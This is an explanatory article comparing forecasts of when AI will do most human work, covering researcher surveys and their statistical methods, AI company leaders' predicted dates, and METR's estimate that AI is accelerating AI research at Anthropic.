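# When will machines be able to do most physical and mental work? How forecasts by AI insiders and outsiders compare

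## The kind of machine being predicted, and who is predicting it

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will be able to do the work people now do for a living. Scientists have made them since the 1950s, and today's differ by decades. Some leaders of AI laboratories expect such machines within one to four years, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2042 under one wording of the question and by 2098 under another that sounds much the same. Those figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account of the survey by the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio.

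The machine being predicted is a single AI system, or a family of closely related systems, that can learn most human jobs, including manual ones. With the right training, it could keep a company's books as an accountant does or, given a suitable body, replace a leaking valve as a plumber does. A system that can do only one job, such as filing tax returns or laying bricks, does not qualify, however well it does that job.

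### Feasible, affordable, in use

A forecaster who predicts when machines will be able to do an electrician's job could mean any of three dates. The first is when a laboratory builds a machine that can wire a house. The second, perhaps years later, is when that machine costs less to run than an electrician costs to hire. The third, later still, is when contractors own such machines, insurers cover them and building inspectors pass their work. Sarma and colleagues use a similar sequence, from capability through deployment to a changed society, and trace much of the apparent disagreement between forecasts to differing definitions and targets. They also find that a good deal of disagreement remains when forecasters share the same definitions and information.

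Most of the well-known forecasts concern the early part of the sequence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the surveys of researchers that the research project AI Impacts ran in 2022 and 2023. In the questions about single tasks, respondents were to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in under a year if it chose to, even if none did. For the broad questions about all human work, the instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption."

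The broad questions still involve cost, because the machine must do the work "better and more cheaply" than people. A robot that wired houses very well but cost three times an electrician's wage would not qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and trained forecasters, instead allows a running cost of up to five times that of the equivalent human labour.

### Three definitions and one electrician

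High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the AI Impacts term for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which the same holds for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is a qualification, such as sitting on a jury. The HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but the FAOL question did not. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition requires only capability, so the 2098 date is for when machines could take over every occupation, whether or not anyone has put them to work.

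Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a more exact test, which requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, within the cost limit above. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers using a looser definition, under which a system must do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of these researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al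 AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll.

The definitions differ on whether a machine must be able to wire a house. HLMI needs a body that can pull cable through a wall cavity and work in a loft, because "every task" includes those tasks. Installing the wiring in a house is also one of the 39 single tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about. FAOL needs such a body too, because electrician is an occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI does not need a body, and its test excludes the whole occupation, even desk work such as pricing a job. Sarma and colleagues' definition is less clear, because a machine that did enough other valuable work could meet it without being able to do an electrician's job.

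Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a four-part definition of AGI that includes robotic ability. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed the forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and found this definition both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind other AI, so requiring it could delay the date when a system qualifies. But the definition doesn't require working independently for long periods, and a system might meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

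None of these definitions matches the machine described at the start. HLMI and FAOL require machines to handle every task or every occupation, while that machine needs to handle only most jobs, so this difference should make their dates too late. They are more lenient in another way, because a collection of specialised machines, each built for one trade, would satisfy both, and no single system would have to learn anything new. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires one system but leaves out physical work.

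### Who makes the forecasts

These forecasters divide roughly into insiders, who work on AI as researchers, founders or laboratory employees, and outsiders, who do not work on it.

AI researchers know how the systems work and which problems have been hard to solve. But Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill. 80,000 Hours adds that a researcher can publish for years on one type of algorithm without understanding trends across the field especially well. The researcher surveys probably also include too few people from the leading companies, because respondents are recruited through publication venues where, Portfolio reports, those companies publish less than they used to.

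Founders and laboratory staff see the next generation of systems before anyone else does, and they watch AI take over parts of their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects the published figures. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour. This first-hand experience is of mental work inside one unusual kind of firm, so it is weak evidence about physical work such as plumbing. Founders may also lean towards optimism because they need to raise money and because people who doubt that AI will amount to much seldom start AI companies. 80,000 Hours judges that company leaders have been too optimistic over the years but among the most accurate about recent progress.

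Insiders disagree among themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth scenarios than the laboratory researchers were.

Both insiders and outsiders build trend models, which project measurable quantities, such as computing power and the money spent on it, forward to a date. These models are appealing because a critic can find the assumption that drives the answer and change it. But different assumptions can give very different answers. The older models that Grace and colleagues list have median dates ranging from 2052 to beyond the year 3000.

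Superforecasters are the only one of these groups selected for past accuracy. They did well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a short time. Many know little about AI, and 80,000 Hours doubts that skill at predicting near-term events necessarily carries over to distant, unprecedented ones.

Economists study wages, costs and how firms adopt new equipment, so their expertise is more useful for predicting whether a machine will be affordable and widely used than whether a laboratory can build it. The general public has no special knowledge of AI, but collectively it knows in detail what every job involves, which AI researchers mostly don't.

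Some people and panels belong to more than one group. Eli Lifland helps lead Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, and also worked on *AI 2027*, a project that forecast when AI would outdo human programmers. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes economists, policy researchers, AI scientists and industry leaders, so its median reflects the views of both insiders and outsiders. Metaculus users are nominally outsiders, but 80,000 Hours suspects they are unusually taken with AI.

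### Reading a forecast as a distribution

A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years. Headlines usually report the median, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Each respondent to that survey supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. They then averaged the curves:

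$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

where $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to HLMI arriving by year $t$, and $n$ is the number of respondents, here 1,714. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out, and another analyst could draw a somewhat different curve from the same answers. The average also hides who thinks what. A pooled 10% for 2027 would come out if every respondent said 10%, and equally if one in ten were certain and the rest gave it no chance. The real answers ran from the next few years to centuries away.

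The forecast gave a 90% chance that no such machine would exist by the end of 2027, so that outcome would hardly refute it. Someone who held the forecast and learned nothing else by then should remove the 10% assigned to earlier dates and rescale the rest. The chance of HLMI by 2047 would then fall from 50% to (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 44%, and the median would move somewhat later than 2047.

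If HLMI had arrived in 2024, the researchers' forecast would have been badly wrong, because it gave so early a date very little probability. The forecast gave a 50% chance that HLMI would still be absent in 2047, so only a much longer wait would be strong evidence against it. Comparing it with a rival forecast allows a quicker test. A hypothetical company founder might have said in 2023 that HLMI had an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence will favour the researchers by a factor of 4.5, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance and the founder gave it 20%. The researchers also predicted dates for many smaller milestones, and some of those dates have already passed.

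Such forecasts can be compared by their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. If there is no HLMI by the end of 2027, the researchers would score 0.10² = 0.01 and the imaginary founder 0.80² = 0.64; if HLMI did exist by then, they would score 0.81 and 0.04. A person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. A reckless forecaster can get lucky on one question, so scorers average over many. There are no resolved forecasts of AGI itself to average yet, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses.

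Conditions attached to a question also change how to read its median. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then, assuming they do, when this will happen. The median answers were 80% to the first part and, for the second, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these gives an unconditional chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. This is approximate, because the medians for the two parts may come from different people.

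Forecasters also differ in where they begin. Those who take the inside view start with what present systems can do, what they lack, and how fast the gap is closing. Those who take the outside view start with how similar cases turned out, such as how long other ambitious technical goals took or how earlier predictions of thinking machines fared. AI insiders and outsiders can each take either view. Most careful forecasters mix the two views, and their forecasts then depend heavily on which past cases they consider similar.

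### Current median dates

The definitions differ from row to row, so these dates are not rival answers to one question.

| Group | Median date | What the date refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2042 | HLMI: every task, physical ones included | Portfolio; answers from December 2024 |
| AI researchers | 2098 | FAOL: every occupation, manual ones included | Portfolio; answers from December 2024 |
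| Laboratory leaders | No pooled median; some say about 2027–2030 | AGI, in each leader's own sense | Sarma and colleagues; early 2026 |
| Trend models based on computing power | 2030s | AGI; definition varies by model | Sarma and colleagues; early 2026 |
| Metaculus users | 2033 | AGI: four conditions, robotics among them | 80,000 Hours; February 2026 |
| Superforecasters | 2047 | AGI: non-physical occupations only, if most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | Forecasting Research Institute; April–May 2026 |
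| Mixed expert panel, economists included | 2050 | AGI: same definition and condition as for superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute; April–May 2026 |
| Economists alone | No separate date | – | – |
| General public | 2037 | Software tasks that take an expert eight hours, at 80% success | Forecasting Research Institute; April–May 2026 |

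## What surveys of AI researchers say

The 2042 date for HLMI comes from a survey of 1,580 people who publish AI research. They are good people to ask because they know the methods at first hand and mostly have no company whose funding depends on the answer. In a large sample, one enthusiast who expects HLMI next year also barely changes the average. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, posted in October 2025, that every policy on AI already depends on some guess about the future. Where no trustworthy model exists, she would often rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

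Surveying more people makes the average forecast more accurate only up to a point. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from person to person, but not the ones everyone shares. If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of any number of forecasts is no more accurate than the average of ten forecasts with independent errors. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same product launches, so their errors are surely correlated to some degree, but nobody knows how much.

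### From 2040 to 2061 and back

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early and much-quoted survey in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 549 people they wrote to, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would match or outdo the typical person in most professions. About two-thirds of the respondents had attended conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI, and probably took the idea more seriously than most. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and their median was 2050.

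The AI Impacts surveys, which began in 2016, asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a harder test than Müller and Bostrom's. Sarma and colleagues describe the AI Impacts results in Müller and Bostrom's wording, which makes the test in the later surveys seem easier than it was. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, and Grace and colleagues report the next two. The dates below for the fourth round come from Portfolio.

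| Fieldwork | Respondents | What machines must do | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | Same as 2016 | 2060 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Same as 2016 | 2042 | 18 |

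*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' notice of the fourth round, describes that round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 round was larger. The table leaves out a 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues because they changed many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

AI Impacts has kept its wording almost unchanged, so if the wording makes answers ten years too late, it presumably does so in every round. The change between rounds is therefore more informative than any single date. The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Chance variation between samples probably doesn't explain this shift. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who received the same question format in 2022 and 2023 and found a highly significant difference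 (*p* = .0001). They also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the new venues held much the same opinions as those from the old ones.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two rounds. It is hard to tell whether researchers learned something from it about the distance to HLMI or were mainly impressed. Both rounds included the same 32 forecasts about single tasks, and these moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. Researchers who had learned that machines were much closer to doing everything should also have expected the individual tasks sooner. Respondents already expected most of these tasks within a decade, so the forecasts had less room to move, but a one-year shift still looks odd next to the thirteen-year shift for HLMI.

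The date researchers forecast has moved earlier in every survey round since 2016, first by one year, then by 13, then by five. If a group's forecast reflects everything the group knows, its next revision is as likely to be later as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that researchers are slow to take new information into account, although three is a very small sample and the first revision was only one year.

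### From three answers to one curve

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). The team first wrote to two random groups of 1,003 people and offered payment to only one group. After comparing the response rates, it offered everybody $50. In total, 1,607 messages bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

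Each respondent then saw a random selection of the questions. Half of those asked about HLMI gave the number of years until they thought it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. The other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, a format that produces later dates.

The gamma curve that the analysts fitted to each respondent's three year-and-probability pairs has the density

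$$f(t) = \frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the number of years from now, $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. If $F(t)$ is the resulting probability that HLMI has arrived by year $t$, and the respondent's pairs are $(t_j, p_j)$, the computer looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that make

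$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j - F(t_j)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that many fits are acceptable but that some of the worst ignore one of the answers. One person gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three answers, however, the combined forecast barely differed from the published one.

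The method of averaging matters more. The analysts average the probabilities for each year, rather than the years people name, so that a few extreme answers don't dominate the result. In 2023 the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

Suppose that only two people answer. Ines names 1.5, 10 and 33 years for her 10%, 50% and 90% points. Karl names 15, 100 and 332 years. A gamma curve with $k = 1$ fits both of them almost perfectly, and it simplifies to $F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$, where $m$ is the person's median, 10 years for Ines and 100 for Karl. The average is then

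$$\bar F(t) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2^{-t/10} + 2^{-t/100}\right)$$

| Years from now | Ines | Karl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |
| 232 | over 99.9% | 80% | 90% |

Ines thinks HLMI will very probably arrive within 26 years, and Karl thinks it very probably won't. The average of their forecasts is a 50% chance by then. A headline would report this as the experts' view, although neither of them holds it. The average's probability for early dates comes almost entirely from Ines, and its probability for late dates from Karl.

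If a third person agrees exactly with Karl, the average reaches 50% after about 46 years. Taking the median probability at each year instead gives 100 years, since two of the three respondents say 100. Adamczewski uses the median in his reanalysis but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The choice between the average and the median depends on how much weight a minority with strong views deserves, which can't be determined from the survey answers.

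### How far apart the respondents are

The real respondents of 2023 were closer together than Ines and Karl, but not by much. Adamczewski's figures show that, among those who named years, 15% put a 50% chance of HLMI seven years away or less (about 2030), and another 15% put it 50 years away or more (about 2073). Those who gave probabilities were just as divided. The most doubtful 15% gave HLMI a chance of 4% or less by 2043, and the most confident 15% gave it at least 75%.

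Grace and colleagues give a narrower confidence interval for their 2023 forecast than for the 2022 one. They caution that the interval narrowed because a larger sample gives a better estimate of average opinion, and that the opinions themselves are as scattered as before.

Some of the disagreement among AI researchers is related to where they studied, which has no obvious connection with technical knowledge. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the first group expected it in 30 years and the second in 74. Both groups publish at the same conferences and use the same methods. Where someone studied may correlate with age, speciality or employer, any of which could account for part of the gap. Still, if knowledge of the field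 determined the forecasts, the two groups should be much closer together. General attitudes to technology probably influence the forecasts too.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then projected that pace forward. For example, if a researcher has spent eight years on speech recognition and thinks the area has covered 40% of the distance in that time, the remaining 60% would take another 12 years. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question.

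This calculation is weaker support than it seems, because the same people supplied both numbers, and people who are optimistic about the date are likely to be optimistic about progress so far. It also assumes a constant pace, which may make its dates too late, since 60% of respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it and only 17% said the first half. But it gives a date for one area at a time, which may be too early for HLMI, since HLMI requires every area to be finished, including the slowest.

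### Who answers and who doesn't

When Grace presented the 2023 results from *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on a forum, a reader objected to the 15% response rate. The reader argued that many researchers are not much concerned about the risks of AI, so they may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. No calculation can rule this out when 85% of those invited did not respond, so any defence of the results has to rest on why they didn't.

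In the *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey would ask about risk. Of those who started, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. She grants that AI safety researchers are probably keener to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers. She also cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003), which suggests that a survey sent to more than 20,000 people can expect a response rate of about 10%.

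These replies mostly defend the survey's figures on human extinction, which have attracted more criticism than its dates. Uneven response rates may also have affected the dates. People who studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and since they expect HLMI sooner, AI Impacts concludes that an unbiased sample would have given an earlier date. The shortage of staff from leading AI companies probably also made the published date later, if the split that Field and colleagues found between laboratory researchers and academics extends to HLMI dates. Safety researchers were eager to respond and may well expect HLMI early, which would have made the date earlier. On balance, the known gaps in the sample suggest that the typical AI researcher expects HLMI somewhat sooner than the published date, though they aren't evidence that this expectation is correct.

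A second objection is that researchers have little practice at forecasting. The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many other subjects, so a respondent has perhaps a minute or two to say when machines will do all human work. As a result, the answers depend on how the question is asked. Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, twice as far as those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, although both formats measure the same belief.

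AI Impacts asks its questions in several formats because the answers are sensitive to the format, and it publishes the differences. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks the right response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than action on the exact numbers. That position is reasonable, but it implies that the surveys are poor evidence for choosing 2042 over 2035 or 2055, though they are still good evidence that many researchers take the prospect of HLMI within a few decades seriously.

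### Doubts about current methods

Another survey seems to point to a much later date. In it, 475 people answered a questionnaire for a 2025 report on the future of AI research by the presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

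The item covered only one route to AGI, scaling up current approaches, and gave no year. The result is therefore not a forecast that AGI is far off, though journalists and commentators sometimes treat it as one. A researcher could think that larger versions of today's systems will never be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea by 2032. It is also unclear what counts as scaling up a current approach. If a laboratory keeps the same kind of model but trains it in a new way, some respondents would call that scaling, while others would call it a new approach.

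The Cybernews poll of October 2026 shows that some researchers believe both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it will arrive within five years or already exists. According to Playtech, 52.4% of the 103 researchers polled said that AGI needs such a breakthrough. In the same poll, 22.3% thought that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, which makes 66% in all. The two groups add up to about 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers must belong to both.

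### How old the answers are

AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers in December 2024. It released the results of its October 2023 survey faster, by early January 2024. Delay matters more in this field than in most because the forecast once shifted by 13 years between two surveys.

Much has happened since the respondents answered. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, saying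 it would help competitors, so outsiders can't check the figure.

A researcher who believed the METR result would have reason to forecast an earlier date for HLMI. It is unclear how much earlier, because faster progress on written tests may do little to help machines with the physical tasks that HLMI includes.

The Cybernews answers are more recent, and the median respondent expected AGI in three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031. Cybernews used its looser definition of AGI and had about one-fifteenth as many respondents as the AI Impacts survey, so the gap between this forecast and 2042 can't be read as the effect of two more years of progress.

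## What company founders and laboratory staff say

The heads of the largest AI companies mostly expect machines to match people at mental work between 2027 and 2029. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave 2042, but their date is for HLMI, which includes physical tasks. None of the company forecasts below gives a date for machines that can do both physical and mental work, so part of the gap comes from the two groups forecasting different things.

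### Dates given in 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, bases his date on scaling laws, the regular improvement in AI models as developers train them with more computing power. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if these laws continue "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is what he calls powerful AI, which would arrive in 2027 or 2028. He also calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which suggests mental work. He had earlier made a broader claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos, quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans "at almost all things", which taken literally includes physical work.

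Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI was two to three years away, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) interprets as 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years, so the late end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A system could pass this test without being able to do physical work.

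Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes bold claims that are hard to test. On 1 December 2026 he said progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that by the end of that year what people expect of AI would have "totally changed", according to Rediff's *Sam Altman Predicts AI Will Fuel* (2026). In November he said AI was already smarter than the best scientists in most cases. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that he offered no evidence and that he has repeatedly predicted AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of the decade.

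OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, repeated this target in a plan they published in June 2026. According to *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, they believe that by then AI systems may be doing a considerable part of the company's research alongside its staff. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast a more demanding milestone, an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement. He gave this about a 30% chance by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Of these forecasts, only Clark's includes numerical probabilities, which are needed to calculate a Brier score.

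Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, posted on 31 August 2026 that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital "(that doesn't require shaping atoms)" at a superhuman level, a forecast that explicitly excludes physical work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of such claims, quotes the post in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) and notes that Musk had given a similar forecast for the end of 2025. In October, Musk said that Tesla would solve the remaining problems with its humanoid robot, Optimus, by the end of 2027 and could then supply it to other companies. iXBT's *Маск* (2026) lists those problems as the robot's AI, mechanical design, reliability and working life. A robot good enough to sell for repetitive factory work could still be far from able to do an electrician's job.

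| Forecaster | What they expect | Date | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "Powerful AI" | 2027–2028, if scaling laws hold | No |
| Hassabis | AGI: all human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | No |
| Altman | AI that surpasses human intelligence | By the end of the decade | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | AI that does a considerable part of the company's research | March 2028 | No |
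| Clark | An AI system that builds its successor unaided | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | No |
| Musk | Anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | No, by his own wording |
| Musk | Optimus ready for customers outside Tesla | End of 2027 | Yes, but only what one product can do |

### What insiders can see

Staff at AI companies test new models early, watch AI take over parts of their own jobs, and know how much computing power their company has bought for the next models. The last of these matters a great deal to anyone who trusts scaling laws. One former laboratory researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside remember both what the systems could do two and four years ago and the arguments made then, since proved false, that progress would stall.

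METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, draws on some of this private evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty, and was sure that faster growth in computing power had not caused it.

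Including unreleased models raised the estimate only modestly. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times in its documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 with the unreleased models included, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An outsider who had read and believed the public document would have been nearly as well informed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks few outsiders believed it. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that METR mostly confirmed what insiders had been saying in public, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. On this question, insiders seem to have been better informed largely because they believed their own estimates.

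METR's headline figure may also be too high. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Without the evidence that Anthropic removed, outsiders can't tell which figure is more accurate.

Watching AI do one's own job is a less reliable guide. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. Suppose that AI does a share $s$ of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The company's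 overall speed-up is then

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/12}$$

which equals 2 when $s$ is about 55%. So employees can be right about the tasks they hand to AI while the company moves only twice as fast. If AI did that 55% instantly, the company would still be only 2.2 times as fast as before.

### From AI research to other jobs

Insiders argue for early dates because they expect AI to automate AI research. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles whole pieces of a research project, and finally runs the research on its own. On this path, research then moves much faster and soon produces systems that can learn other jobs. OpenAI's plan follows the same order, with an automated researcher first and then a faster economy.

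Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's research still advances mainly with AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, writes in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it's hard to say by how much. Fifteen of Field and colleagues' interviewees distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and they often expected the deciding to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas.

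A system that could do AI research might still struggle with other mental jobs. Much AI research consists of writing code, and a developer can often test the result against a score within hours or days, which makes the work unusually easy to automate. Most jobs have no such score. For example, a head teacher who expels a pupil may not learn for years whether the decision was right. METR warned that its own measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz treats full automation of AI research and the ability to do every digital task as separate milestones for this sort of reason. He puts the chance of reaching the first in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

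Amodei accepts in principle that physical work depends on things that faster thinking can't speed up much. *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) cites his remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" as a reminder that physical bottlenecks remain. Yet Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'* reports that on 10 November 2026 he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, called this unlikely. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* (Kalinic) quotes Ricks as saying that proof from randomised trials in people takes longest.

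A robot electrician would face similar delays. Suppose that developing one would take ten years, with five spent on design and programming and five on building prototypes and testing them in real houses. AI that did the design and programming ten times as fast would cut the total to five and a half years, and infinitely fast AI would cut it only to five. AI might also shorten the testing, for example by simulating houses, but an observer would need to know by how much.

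The early dates for a machine that can do most jobs, including manual ones, therefore depend most on the step from mental to physical work, and the insiders' private evidence is least useful for predicting that step.

### Insiders who expect slower progress

Field and colleagues' interviews are the best available comparison of laboratory staff with other AI researchers, but the sample is small. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers did not ask participants to predict a year. Seven participants worked at a leading AI company, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from other businesses and non-profit organisations. The team recruited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and through personal networks, so most participants had probably thought about the subject already.

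The laboratory researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. The academics' answers varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. But only two of the 25 clearly rejected the possibility that AI could improve itself. One limitation is that the first author alone devised the categories for analysing the interviews, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to sort some of the answers.

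Part of the difference may come from who joins the laboratories and how people talk there, rather than from anything staff have seen. Participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the laboratories, so these people already expected rapid progress when they arrived. Laboratory staff discuss the prospect regularly, and their managers encourage them to, while academics have incentives to avoid the subject. A doctoral student said that an academic who raises it risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot", and a laboratory researcher thought academics feared for their funding.

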